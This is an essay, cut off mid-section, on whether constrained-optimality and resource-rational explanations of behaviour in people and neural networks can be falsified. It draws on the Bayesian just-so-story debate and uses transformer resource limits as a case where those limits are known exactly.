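# Can constrained-optimality explanations be falsified when a network's resources are exactly known?

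## What a constrained-optimality account claims and what would count as testing it

A constrained-optimality account explains behaviour as the best that a system can achieve for a stated goal, in a stated environment, with limited resources. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have built such accounts of people and animals for decades, and researchers now build them for artificial neural networks too. The accounts are appealing because an error that looks like a defect may be a consequence of doing well elsewhere with little memory or time. However, an analyst who chooses the limits after seeing the error may always find some that make the error optimal.

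A small network that adds pairs of numbers using two layers, or successive stages of computation, might make errors on sums with long chains of carried digits. A constrained-optimality account could claim that this is the best any network with so few layers can do. The most direct refutation would be another network of the same depth and size that scores better on the same sums. If the errors remain after adding a third layer and retraining, the lack of layers probably did not cause them. A single wrong answer is weak evidence against the claim, because "best" refers to an average over all the sums, and the best two-layer network may well get rare long carries wrong to get the common short ones right.

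The person who made the remark could still defend it. Perhaps the original network learned mostly from short numbers, so long ones hardly affected its score. Perhaps no training procedure would have found the better network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Or perhaps the limit that mattered was the precision of the arithmetic, not the layers. Any of these replies may be correct, but each changes the claim, so a fair test depends on what the person had committed to beforehand.

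### From ideal behaviour to the best available program

In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with one whose choices fit the information and computing power that organisms actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that Simon emphasised methods that are good enough, such as satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a preset standard. Interpreting bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints became popular later, particularly among economists.

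The psychologist John R. Anderson introduced rational analysis around 1990. The analyst specifies the goal of a cognitive system, models its environment formally, assumes as little as possible about computational limits, derives the behaviour that would best serve the goal, and compares it with experimental results. If the predictions are off, the analyst revises the analysis and repeats the process. *Is human cognition adaptive?* (Anderson, 1991) states that the predictions come from the statistical structure of the environment, not from an assumed structure of the mind. Memory is the standard example. If its job is to keep available what a person will probably need next, then how readily people forget something should depend on how likely they are to need it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a check on that premise, which found that words recurred in New York Times headlines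 in roughly the way the memory model assumed.

Rational analysis can also be applied to language models, whose training goal is known. Developers train these networks mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes work by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned from this goal that a model should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability ought not to matter. Their reasoning did not depend on the model's size. In line with this prediction, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29.

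Resources entered the definition of optimality itself through computer science. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave a formal definition of bounded optimality, the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. They illustrate the need for it with chess. One can describe a player who always makes the move with the highest expected value under tournament rules, but no program on an ordinary computer plays that way, since the clock runs out first. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program and not for the best move. With a hard limit, a bound that no allowed solution may exceed, the definition reads:

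l* = argmax V(l), over all programs l that machine M can run

Here V(l) is the expected score of program l, averaged over the environments that the machine may face and weighted by their probabilities, and "argmax" picks out the program for which that score is highest. The other form of constrained optimality puts a resource cost in place of the bound, that is, a price subtracted from the score for each unit of a resource used:

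l* = argmax [V(l) − λ · C(l)]

C(l) is the amount of the resource that program l consumes, and λ is the penalty per unit. In both forms, the solution l* is the constrained optimum.

Russell and Subramanian prove a small theorem for each form. They consider a machine that can choose among several decision procedures, each with a run time and a quality, as a mail sorter might when it reads addresses. Under a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. Under a fixed penalty per second, it is the procedure with the highest quality after the penalty is subtracted. The best procedure can differ between the two cases. Three procedures in the paper's illustration have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a six-second deadline, the middle one is best. With a fixed penalty per second, it is never the single best choice.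 The slowest procedure is best when the penalty is below 0.1 per second, the fastest is best when it is above 0.1, and all three tie at 0.1. An analyst who sees the machine consistently choose the middle procedure therefore has evidence against a fixed penalty per second, whatever its size.

Psychologists then adopted the definition. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) turned it into a framework for explaining human behaviour, in which a theory consists of a bounded machine, an environment to which it has adapted, and a utility function that scores outcomes. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) developed the method of that name, which derives models of thinking from the best use of limited computation. Its working formula combines the two forms by limiting the options to strategies that a brain can execute and scoring each one by the value of its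 result minus a penalty for the time and mental resources it uses.

### Bayesian prediction, with and without a limit

In many of these accounts, the ideal behaviour is Bayesian prediction. For example, urn A holds 80% red balls and 20% blue, and urn B holds 20% red and 80% blue. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, then draws balls from it one at a time, putting each one back. The task is to state the probability that the next ball is red.

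Before any draw, each urn has a probability of 0.5, the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed draws if a given urn is the source. For two reds, it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with urn A and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 with urn B. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. Urn A now has a probability of 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, and the chance of a third red is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 76%.

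Now suppose the predictor can use only the most recent ball. After a red, its best answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, whatever came before. On average this scores worse than the full calculation, but no predictor limited to that ball can do better, so 68% is a constrained optimum under a hard limit on memory.

A predictor that answers "68%" after two reds might remember only the last ball, or it might have perfect memory and a prior for urn A of 0.2 instead of 0.5. A blue followed by a red would distinguish the two, because the one-ball predictor would answer 68% again and the predictor with perfect memory would answer 32%.

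### Where an analyst can adjust the account

The urn example contains most of the parts that an analyst has to specify, and the analyst can change any of them after a prediction fails.

| Part | What the analyst states | A change that could rescue the account |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The score to maximise | Speed counted for more than accuracy |
| Environment, or prior | How often each situation occurs | The system had adapted to a different mix of cases |
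| Likelihood | How probable each observation is under each hypothesis | The observations carried less information than the analyst assumed |
| Limits | Which programs the system can run | Memory was smaller than the analyst assumed |
| Costs | The price of each unit of a resource | Each extra step was more expensive |
| Optimum reached | That evolution, learning or training found the best allowed program | Learning had stopped too early |

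Such changes can be discoveries. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, compares them with the history of astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravitation, suspected an unseen body, and in 1846 found Neptune. They gave up the assumption that no other planet was pulling on Uranus. This was an auxiliary assumption, a further premise that a theory needs to make a prediction and that may be at fault if the prediction fails. Astronomers also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody found one, and the fault turned out to lie in Newton's law.

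Fleig-Goldstein regards mismatches between people and optimal models as clues of this kind, and lists possible causes, including imprecise priors, the wrong utility function, a badly approximated ideal solution, a missing resource cost and, last, the assumption of optimality. In practice researchers seldom question that last assumption, which is one reason they are accused of telling just-so stories. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014), in *Utility Maximization and Bounds on Human Information Processing*, openly treat a failed prediction as an opportunity to revise the theory of the bounds, so the optimality assumption "is maintained (but not tested)". Their example is a study by Holmes and Cohen, who calculated the performance that would earn the most reward in a simple two-choice task and found that people fell short of it. Holmes and Cohen then proposed two further bounds, people's imprecise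 sense of time and the mental effort of fine adjustments. Both bounds are plausible, but the shortfall that prompted them cannot also be independent evidence for them.

Lieder and Griffiths's procedure has the same loop. After a significant mismatch, the analyst refines the assumed problem or architecture and derives a new model. The analyst may stop with a mismatch remaining if reasonable attempts to model the constraints from the available evidence have failed to remove it. Lieder and Griffiths also describe resource rationality as a methodological device and think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In either version, an experiment can test the premise that the system found the optimum only in combination with assumptions about its goal, environment, limits and costs.

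### What makes a test severe

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and the philosopher Karl Popper took this property to be the mark of a scientific theory. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already noticed that an observation contradicts only the whole set of premises behind a prediction, and that logic leaves open which premise to drop. This problem is worse than usual for a constrained-optimality account because so many of its premises can be adjusted. The claim that a predictor is optimal under some limit or other excludes very little, but if the claim specifies an even prior and a memory of one ball, it excludes every answer except 68% after a red.

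The price λ is often a free parameter, meaning that an analyst sets it by fitting the behaviour to be explained. In Fleig-Goldstein's main example, Sanborn and colleagues found that people's choices when sorting objects into categories resemble those of a program that keeps one candidate grouping at a time, picked at random in proportion to its probability. Thomas Icard later ran simulations in which a program with ten candidates performed better. To reconcile this with optimality, Icard suggested that extra candidates have a cost, and estimated that a second one would be worth keeping only if it cost less than 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction. At a higher price, the human strategy is optimal. But this price was introduced to explain the mismatch, and nobody had measured it separately. Fleig-Goldstein proposes that a newly added cost should improve predictions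 beyond the discrepancies that suggested it, and this has yet to be tested for Icard's cost.

Philosophers say that an account accommodates a result when it matches a result that was used to build or adjust it, and they contrast this with prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the early literature defined a prediction as a consequence that nobody had yet verified when the theory was constructed. It is more useful to ask whether the analyst used the result. A finding from 1990 can count as a prediction of an account from 2020 if it played no part in choosing the goal, the limits or the penalty on resource use.

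Even a true prediction may provide little support for an account. If an account of the adding network correctly predicts more errors on longer numbers, almost every rival account would have passed the same test. The better standard is a severe test, one that the account had a good chance of failing if it were false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who develops this notion, points out in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) that novelty and severity do not always go together. In the urn example, "more than 50% after two reds" is a weak test of the one-ball account, because a predictor with full memory passes it too. "68% after a blue and a red" is a much more severe test, because a predictor with full memory and an even prior would give 50%.

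Lewis and colleagues adopt two rules that go some way toward this. The first is that the optimal program must be chosen by its score alone, without using the data to be explained. The second is that a match with behaviour supports the assumed limits only if an account without those limits fails to match. Their first worked case illustrates the second rule. People heard a tone and saw a pattern, and had to respond to the tone by voice and then to the pattern by hand, with points for speed and a penalty for the wrong order. Psychologists had often taken the delay in the second response as evidence of a bottleneck that lets the mind select only one response at a time. Lewis and colleagues report the best programs for two machines, one with the bottleneck and one without. Both programs produced the delay, so the delay alone is not evidence for the bottleneck. However, the machine with the bottleneck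 came closer to the exact human response times.

A model with a free parameter can sometimes still be tested. In another of their cases, people looked along a row of six four-letter strings and judged whether all of them were words. The analysts had independent grounds for every property of the model's machinery except the amount of noise in perception. They fitted the noise level separately for each competing machine, and the machine with realistic delays in eye movement still matched people's viewing times best. They chose the noise levels to fit the data, but that choice did not determine which machine fitted best. Measuring the limit in a separate task is better still. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a study by Dimov, Anderson and Betts that estimated the precision of people's movements from simple tasks and, assuming optimal choices, predicted how the same people would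 differ in playing a fast video game.

### The parts of a transformer

Designers of neural networks fix many of the corresponding limits before training. Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token.

The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the network's width. A wider network can carry more information about each position in the text. The layers update these lists in order, each using the previous layer's results. The number of layers, or depth, therefore limits how many sequential steps of computation the network can perform before it produces a token, although a model that writes out intermediate results can use them as new input.

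The attention heads in a layer move information between positions. Each head computes a weighted average over the tokens available to it, with weights that depend on their content, so a head might pick out the most recent name or the previous occurrence of the current word. The number of heads limits how many such averages a layer can form at once. Numerical precision is the number of bits that store each value. A 16-bit format can distinguish at most 65,536 values, and differences too small for the format to represent disappear in rounding. The context window is the largest number of tokens the network can process at once, and text outside it has no effect on the prediction. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, a width of 768, 12 heads per layer and a context window of 1,024 tokens.

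Training adjusts the weights to reduce the training loss. For a language model, this loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over the training text. A lower loss means better prediction, so the negative of the loss can serve as the score V. Training makes many small corrections to the weights and is not generally guaranteed to reach the lowest loss the architecture allows, which is why "optimum reached" has its own row in the table above. When the data are partly random, as with draws from an urn, even the lowest possible loss is above zero because the next outcome cannot always be predicted.

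After training, a network's weights normally stay fixed, but it can still use examples in its input to make better predictions, which is called in-context learning. An experimenter can train a small transformer on thousands of sequences of red and blue draws, each from a freshly chosen urn, and then show it a new sequence. To predict well, the network has to infer which urn the draws in its context window came from. The experimenter knows the urns and the chance of picking each, so they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the ideal answer after every draw. If the context window holds only one ball, the best attainable answer after a red ball is 68%, which the experimenter can calculate before training starts.

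## The just-so-story objection and the replies to it

In Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902), the camel gets its hump as a punishment for refusing to work. Scientists borrowed the title as a name for explanations that fit a known fact and have no other support. The best-known statement of the criticism is a 1979 paper by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. They described what they called the adaptationist programme, in which a biologist divides an organism into traits, proposes an advantage for each one and, if a proposal fails, proposes another. Biologists who think this way seldom consider that a trait may have no purpose of its own. Gould and Lewontin compared such traits to spandrels, the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. Any builder who rests a dome on arches gets spandrels, although in St Mark's Basilica in Venice mosaics fill them so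 neatly that the spaces seem to exist for the mosaics.

Gould and Lewontin also complained that adaptationists explained a trait's apparent imperfections as the best compromise between competing demands, so that even a defect counted as a sign of good design. A constrained-optimality account invites the same complaint if its author chooses the constraints after seeing the defect.

### Bowers and Davis on Bayesian models

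*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) raised the just-so-story objection against the claim that people perceive, remember and reason almost as well as Bayes' rule allows. Bowers and Davis argue that a modeller can alter the prior, the likelihood and the utility function after seeing the results, which lets a Bayesian model match almost any behaviour. Simpler models that do no Bayesian calculation often match the same behaviour equally well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the mind works in a Bayesian way or comes close to the optimum.

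One of their cases is an illusion of speed. Things seem to move more slowly when they are hard to see, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002 Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this with a model in which the visual system expects most things to move slowly. A clear image outweighs this expectation, but with a faint image the expectation counts for more and lowers the estimate. In the simplest version, the prior and the likelihood are bell-shaped curves, the prior is centred on zero, and the result is:

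perceived speed = measured speed × P / (P + N)

P is the variance, or spread, of the prior, and N is the variance of the noise in the image. If P is nine times N, a car that the eyes register at 50 km/h seems to move at 45 km/h. If fog makes N equal to P, the same car seems to move at 25 km/h.

Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the slow prior and defended it by how much it could explain. To match the size of the effects as well as their direction, they added a function that converts an image's contrast into perceived contrast. According to Bowers and Davis, the only justification for this function was the better fit. The model's factor P / (P + N) is always below one, so poor visibility can only reduce perceived speed. But Thompson, Brooks and Hammett found in 2006 that people often overestimate fast speeds at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli responded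 that a Bayesian model could fit such a result with a prior that rises again at high speeds. Such a prior would raise the estimated speed of a fast object when its image is faint.

Bowers and Davis are right that the new prior had no support apart from the data it was meant to fit. But the original model was easy to refute, since it ruled out the overestimates that Thompson and colleagues found. The looser claim that some prior makes people's perception of speed optimal is hard to refute, but it still rules out some results, because the same prior has to work at every level of contrast.

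Utility functions are as easy to change as priors. Football goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always dive early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie suggested that diving early is optimal because a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal while standing still than while diving. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable, but they object that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, by assuming that goalkeepers care only about saving goals.

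Dennis Norris and his colleagues repeatedly changed the likelihood in the Bayesian Reader, his model of how people recognise words. The original version borrowed an older model's scheme for representing letters, which left it unable to explain why a brief flash of "talbe" helps people recognise "TABLE". Norris and Kinoshita adopted a different scheme in 2007, and Norris and colleagues advocated yet another in 2010. The prior was also flexible. It began as the frequency of each word, but Norris noted that it could also include the age at which people learn a word, which affects how fast they recognise it. Bowers and Davis object to Norris's statement that the model's behaviour follows entirely from the requirement to make optimal decisions, not to the practice of revising a model that fails.

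An assumption can also work in one task and fail in a closely related one. In Peter Wason's card puzzle, four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and people choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". The logically correct choice is to turn over the A and the 7, but people often choose the A and the 2. Oaksford and Chater argued that this choice is close to optimal for someone who wants to learn whether A and 2 tend to go together, if both are rare. However, when other researchers applied the model to 65 experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion follows from an if-then statement, they had to assume that the corresponding events were common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people treat the statement as a conjecture in the card task and as an assertion in the other experiments. This may be so, but Bayes' rule does not imply it,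 and Bowers and Davis count it as another assumption added in response to the data.

Critics also ask whether a simpler model would have done as well. In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students to predict the life span of a man who had reached a given age, such as 18, 61 or 96, and to make similar predictions about other quantities. The answers often matched Bayesian predictions based on real-world statistics, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum inferred that people make everyday predictions from accurate priors. But Mozer, Pashler and Homaei fitted the same data equally well with a model that uses only two remembered cases. In later experiments by Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, the Bayesian model did better than the two-memory model. Bowers and Davis think a still simpler rule might work for life spans: people know that life expectancy is about 75, and add a few years for anyone already older.

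They extend this criticism to Anderson's account of memory, which uses newspaper headlines as evidence. As Becker pointed out, human minds produce headlines, so the headlines may reflect the pattern of human memory rather than explain it.

Bowers and Davis also say they would be persuaded if modellers chose the priors, likelihoods and other parts of a model from the problem and the environment, "without regard to the data themselves". They allow independent constraints from biology and from processing limits such as short-term memory. A constrained-optimality account can meet this demand if its limits are not inferred from the behaviour it explains. Researchers have to infer people's processing limits, but a neural network's designers specify many of its limits themselves.

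### Choosing the task and the model

A modeller who never adjusts a prior may still mislead readers by testing only tasks that people do well. Marcus and Davis (2013) illustrate this with intuitive physics. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum had shown people computer images of block towers and asked whether each tower would fall. They explained the answers with a model that applies Newtonian mechanics to slightly blurred block positions, and its predictions were close to what people said. Marcus and Davis applied the model to predicting which way a balance beam will tip, which involves the same physical principles. With any reasonable amount of blur, the model always gets the answer right, but children and many adults make mistakes. They may, for instance, count the weights on each side and ignore how far each weight is from the pivot.

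This was a severe test because researchers applied the model to a new task without changing its main assumptions, and it could easily have failed. The failure counts against the broad claim that people judge physical events by Newtonian mechanics plus perceptual noise, although a narrower claim about towers could still be true. Marcus and Davis list similar contrasts in other areas, including memory and word learning, and suspect that researchers report successes more often than failures.

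Marcus and Davis also show how much can depend on an assumption that looks harmless. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to guess the length of a poem, given that a friend's favourite line was line 12. They took the prior from the lengths of poems in an online collection, which seems to leave little to adjust. But the model also needs the probability that a reader would pick line 12 from a poem of a given length, and they assumed that every line was equally likely to be the favourite. Marcus and Davis checked a collection of favourite passages and found that these were generally first or last lines, with last lines chosen about twice as often as first lines. If so, a favourite on line 12 strongly suggests that the poem has 12 lines. A model with this correction makes very different predictions, and people's answers no longer look optimal.

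The analyst can also choose the rule that turns probabilities into choices. In an experiment by Frank and Goodman, participants saw three objects, two of them blue, and had to refer to a blue one that was also the only circle. "Circle" identifies it with certainty, while "blue" leaves a 50% chance of being right. Frank and Goodman's model assigns each word a probability in proportion to how specific it is, which gives "circle" 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%. Participants who divided $100 between the words according to how likely they were to use them put 67% on "circle". The model is presented as rational, but it matches this result so closely because its choice rule is not optimal. A speaker who wants to be understood should say "circle" every time. Marcus and Davis suspect that the instruction to divide the money also discouraged all-or-nothing answers.

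In *Relevant and Robust*, Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) defended the research programme, pointing out that their work on communication had used the same kind of choice rule throughout, a "soft max" rule that favours better options without always choosing the best. In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis conceded this point and called it the best in the reply, but found no principle that selects the rule in other areas. Some models always choose the most probable option, some choose in proportion to probability, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum used the median. Two studies of how people predict the path of a ball used different rules for very similar tasks, one of them with four parameters tuned to the data.

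Marcus and Davis also examined a model of how babies reason about squeaky toys, in which the babies weigh four hypotheses. They counted 43 hypotheses that seemed about equally plausible beforehand, and more than 7,500 Bayesian models that a theorist could have built from them. The general theory therefore contributed little to the choice of this model, although the count is not evidence that anyone tried thousands of others. Using a rule consistently, as Goodman and colleagues did, removes some of the theorist's freedom to choose, because a rule settled in earlier work cannot have been picked to fit a later result.

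### Frameworks, models and the question of optimality

In the earlier reply to Bowers and Davis, *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues go further and question whether unfalsifiability is the right charge. They separate a theoretical framework from the models built within it. A model makes specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon and can be refuted by experiments, while a framework supplies the tools for making models. No single experiment can refute the germ theory of disease or evolution by natural selection, and they place the Bayesian approach in the same category. A framework succeeds if it keeps producing models whose new predictions prove correct, and fails if its models need constant patching.

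Griffiths and colleagues also deny that Bayesian models are unusually flexible. The builder of a neural-network model of thinking chooses an architecture, a learning method, a starting state and a set of training examples. These choices are less visible than a prior that the modeller has to state. Non-Bayesian models of reading, for instance, commonly make a word easier to recognise in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Griffiths and colleagues say the modellers chose the logarithm because it fits the data, and argue that the Bayesian Reader at least gives a reason why frequency should matter, since common words are more probable before the reader has seen any letters.

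Griffiths and colleagues concede that even the most fervent Bayesian does not believe that people are optimal, and that the hypothesis should have a prior probability of zero. In their view, an optimal solution helps to explain why people behave as they do, and a match between behavior and that solution is a reason to look for practical methods that approximate the solution.

When 70% of the cards in a pack show an A and 30% a B, people tend to guess A about 70% of the time, which is called probability matching. This makes them right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the cards, while guessing A every time would make them right on 70%. Bowers and Davis attribute the behaviour to a simple network that adjusts its connections after each error. Griffiths and colleagues cite a proposal by Vul and others that people draw one sample from their probabilities and act on it, which is a reasonable strategy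 when a correct answer is worth little compared with the time and effort of drawing more. The proposal also predicts that if a correct answer becomes more valuable, people should draw more samples and choose the likelier option more often.

Separating frameworks from models is sound, and it clarifies the case of the speed illusion. The model with a slow prior failed for fast objects, and modelers used the framework to propose another prior. By Griffiths and colleagues' standard, that was progress only if the new prior went on to predict something else. But if the framework is only a set of tools, a model's success supports that model's assumptions and is little evidence about whether people are close to optimal in general.

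In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis agree that the critical question about a framework is whether it is productive. They say that they never claimed Bayesian models had more free parameters than others, and that they stressed flexibility because Bayesians so often present their models as more constrained. They also doubt that a model's success is strong evidence even for its own assumptions, since other priors and likelihoods may fit the data equally well. They point to the many articles with titles that advertise optimality. Griffiths, Goodman and their colleagues have said that demonstrating optimality is not their goal, and Rahnev and Denison (2018) similarly contrast this with published claims that human perception is close to optimal.

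Some Bayesian modellers partly agree with the critics. Frank (2013), who co-authored the blue-circle experiment, writes that optimality claims seem unfalsifiable to many people because modellers rarely specify the problem and the assumptions independently.

### Adding limits to the ideal

Resource-rational analysis, the method of Lieder and Griffiths, directly answers one of these criticisms, Bowers and Davis's complaint that Bayesian theorists neglected what goes on inside the head. It includes limits on memory, time and computation in the definition of the optimum. An analyst can then explain an error by a shortage of memory instead of an odd prior, but the analyst must also choose the limits.

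Anderson foresaw this difficulty when he developed rational analysis. As Fleig-Goldstein recounts, Anderson thought that cognitive limits were as hard to observe as goals, and that serious assumptions about them would add too many degrees of freedom. He therefore allowed only the limits that any real thinker must have, such as being unable to do a calculation that needs more time and space than the universe contains. Icard calls rational analysis with richer limits a "higher-risk higher-gain enterprise". The risk is that an analyst can often find some limit that makes a given error optimal, although mathematical results show that even a freely chosen cost function cannot fit every pattern of behaviour.

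Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 article raised related objections. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs objected that the method does not restrict what counts as a constraint, so the limits used in different areas often have nothing in common. For example, one model may limit the number of samples a person draws, while another penalizes time spent. If each task gets its own kind of limit, a model's success on one task cannot support the limit assumed for another. Bates, Sims and Jacobs argued for a framework with more principled constraints.

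Ernest Davis and Marcus argued that computational limits fall far short of explaining all human failings, and that a large body of experiments conflicts with the attempt to justify all of these failings as optimal. A commentary by Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues described errors that seem to go in the wrong direction. When people lift two objects of equal weight but different size, the smaller one feels heavier. Someone who expects large things to be heavy and combines this expectation with the evidence in a Bayesian way should, if anything, find the larger one heavier. A shortage of memory or time might weaken the effect of the expectation, but it is hard to see why it would reverse it. Cases like this are useful to both sides because a convenient limit is hardest to find for them.

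Dobromir Rahnev raised a different objection, arguing that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes slide from using resource-rational analysis as a method for building models to claiming that people are resource-rational. He argued that the method and the claim should stay entirely separate. A researcher can assume optimal use of resources to find a good model without believing the assumption, just as an engineer might begin with a frictionless machine. But if the researcher revises the limits until the model fits, the fit cannot show that people are resource-rational, because the procedure was designed to produce it.

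In their response, Lieder and Griffiths presented resource-rational analysis as a methodological advance that extends rational models to the processes of thinking, differences between people and changes over time. This position largely accepts Rahnev's distinction, and it means that the evidence has to come from particular models and from whether the limits they assume are real.

### Departures from the optimum as evidence

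Fleig-Goldstein defends the method by focusing on these limits. Very different mechanisms can produce the same good performance, so a match between people and an optimal model reveals little about how people think. Mistakes reveal more, just as a teacher has more reason to suspect cheating when two students give the same wrong answer in an exam than when they give the same right answer, which both may have known. On this view, researchers need optimal models because they cannot identify a departure from the optimum without first working out what the optimum is.

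Astronomers had long struggled to explain anomalies in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn, and eventually traced them to a subtle interaction between the two planets. Once they included this interaction in their calculations, they could see a discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus, which led them to Neptune, whose pull explained it. Fleig-Goldstein hopes for a similar sequence in psychology, in which accounting for each newly discovered limit makes the model more accurate and exposes a smaller discrepancy.

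The main example is categorisation. Suppose someone has seen various insects, some of which sting, and wants to predict whether a new one will. In Anderson's ideal solution, the person considers every way of grouping the insects seen so far, works out how well each grouping explains their appearance and stings, and updates the probability of each grouping by Bayes' rule. This soon becomes impractical, since there are 115,975 ways to sort ten insects into groups. Anderson therefore proposed that people settle on the most probable grouping after each insect and consider only how to fit the next one into it.

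Sanborn and colleagues objected that this shortcut was arbitrary, and compared several ways of approximating the ideal. One of them, the particle filter, keeps a fixed number of candidate groupings. After each new object, it draws candidates at random, favoring more probable ones, and discards the rest. It came fairly close to the ideal with 100 candidates, but it matched people best with only one, and then it also reproduced two of their departures from the ideal. The first is that people's answers depend on the order in which they see the objects, which makes sense if they carry forward only one grouping and early examples shape it. The second is that people choose groupings in proportion to their probability. If the ideal solution gives one grouping a 90% probability and another 10%, about 90% of people choose the first and 10% the second.

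This supports the single-candidate program better than a good average score would, because an arbitrary approximation would probably not produce both patterns. But it does not show that a single candidate is optimal. Ten candidates did better than one in Icard's simulations, so Icard suggested that adding a second candidate uses resources worth at least 1–2% of what a right prediction gains over a wrong one. Icard also found that Anderson's method, which always keeps the most probable grouping, did slightly better than keeping one at random. To explain this, Icard suggested that computation in the brain is naturally noisy and that removing the noise takes energy. If that energy is worth more than 2–3% of the same gain, the random method is optimal.

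These figures give only a lower bound on the cost of a second candidate. If a correct prediction is worth $1 more than a wrong one, the human strategy is optimal whether a second candidate costs three cents or three dollars. Other research gives Icard independent grounds for thinking that the brain is noisy, but it does not establish what it would cost to remove the noise from this task.

Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a discrepancy almost always has more than one possible cause. Planets with many different masses and positions could have produced the irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the cause need not have been a planet. In psychology, the best strategy under the real limits may not resemble the Bayesian ideal at all. Fleig-Goldstein therefore requires a newly added constraint to improve predictions elsewhere too.

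Icard's costs have yet to meet this condition, and there is an obstacle that astronomers did not face. Newton's law specifies how strongly a planet of a given mass pulls on every other body, so an astronomer who infers a new planet can calculate its effects throughout the solar system. The assumption of optimality does not specify whether the cost of keeping a second grouping of insects also applies to remembering a second telephone number. To make a prediction about another task, the analyst needs a further theory of which tasks share the cost. Astronomers could also point a telescope at Neptune's predicted position and see the planet.

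Work on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number, comes nearer to meeting the condition. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues explain it as the result of adjusting the estimate step by step and stopping when the expected gain in accuracy no longer justifies another step. According to Fleig-Goldstein, this model reproduces the conditions under which anchoring is stronger or weaker, including Epley and Gilovich's odd finding that offering people money for accuracy reduced the bias when they had come up with the starting number themselves, but not when the experimenter had supplied it. The model therefore does more than posit one constraint to explain one discrepancy. But Epley and Gilovich published this work in 2005 and 2006, years before the model, so their results count as predictions only to the extent that the modellers did not use them in building it.

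Fleig-Goldstein argues that such discoveries could outlast the assumption of optimality, just as astronomers still knew the planets' masses and positions after Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. That could be true of a constraint that researchers have confirmed by other means, but not of one they proposed only to make the assumption fit the data.

Measuring the limit first avoids much of this difficulty. In an experiment by Ernst and Banks, which Bowers and Davis discuss, people judged the height of a ridge by sight, by touch or by both. Ernst and Banks measured the reliability of each sense separately, at several levels of visual noise, and calculated from these measurements how well people could do with both. The best method weights each sense by the inverse of its variance, so if touch has four times the variance of sight, sight should receive 80% of the weight. People using both senses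 performed very close to this optimum, and the single-sense measurements left little room to adjust the prediction. Bowers and Davis accept the result and dispute only the inference that the brain uses a Bayesian method, because simpler ways of combining the senses might do nearly as well and researchers had seldom tested them.

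## What an unknown limit can and cannot explain away

The just-so-story objection becomes exact if an analyst may assume any limit at all. Call the observed behaviour b. With a hard limit, the analyst assumes that b is the only program the system can run. The best program on a list of one is b, however badly it scores. With a resource cost, the analyst assumes that b is free and that every other program costs more than it would gain:

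C(b) = 0, and λ · C(l) > V(l) − V(b) for every other program l

Suppose a predictor in the urn task answers "10%" after every draw, and the best possible predictor would earn three points more. If the analyst assumes a limit that deducts four points for doing anything else, always answering "10%" is the constrained optimum. The analyst could have explained a predictor that always answered "90%" in the same way, so we learn nothing about the predictor from the fit. No serious analyst proposes a limit like this, but calling behavior "optimal" rules out nothing until the analyst restricts the limits, the prior or the goal.

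### Choosing the prior or the goal

A researcher who is free to choose the prior can explain away less than one who is free to choose the resource limit. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem, which is roughly that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is either the best rule for some prior or a limit of such rules. The second case is unnecessary if there are only finitely many possible states.

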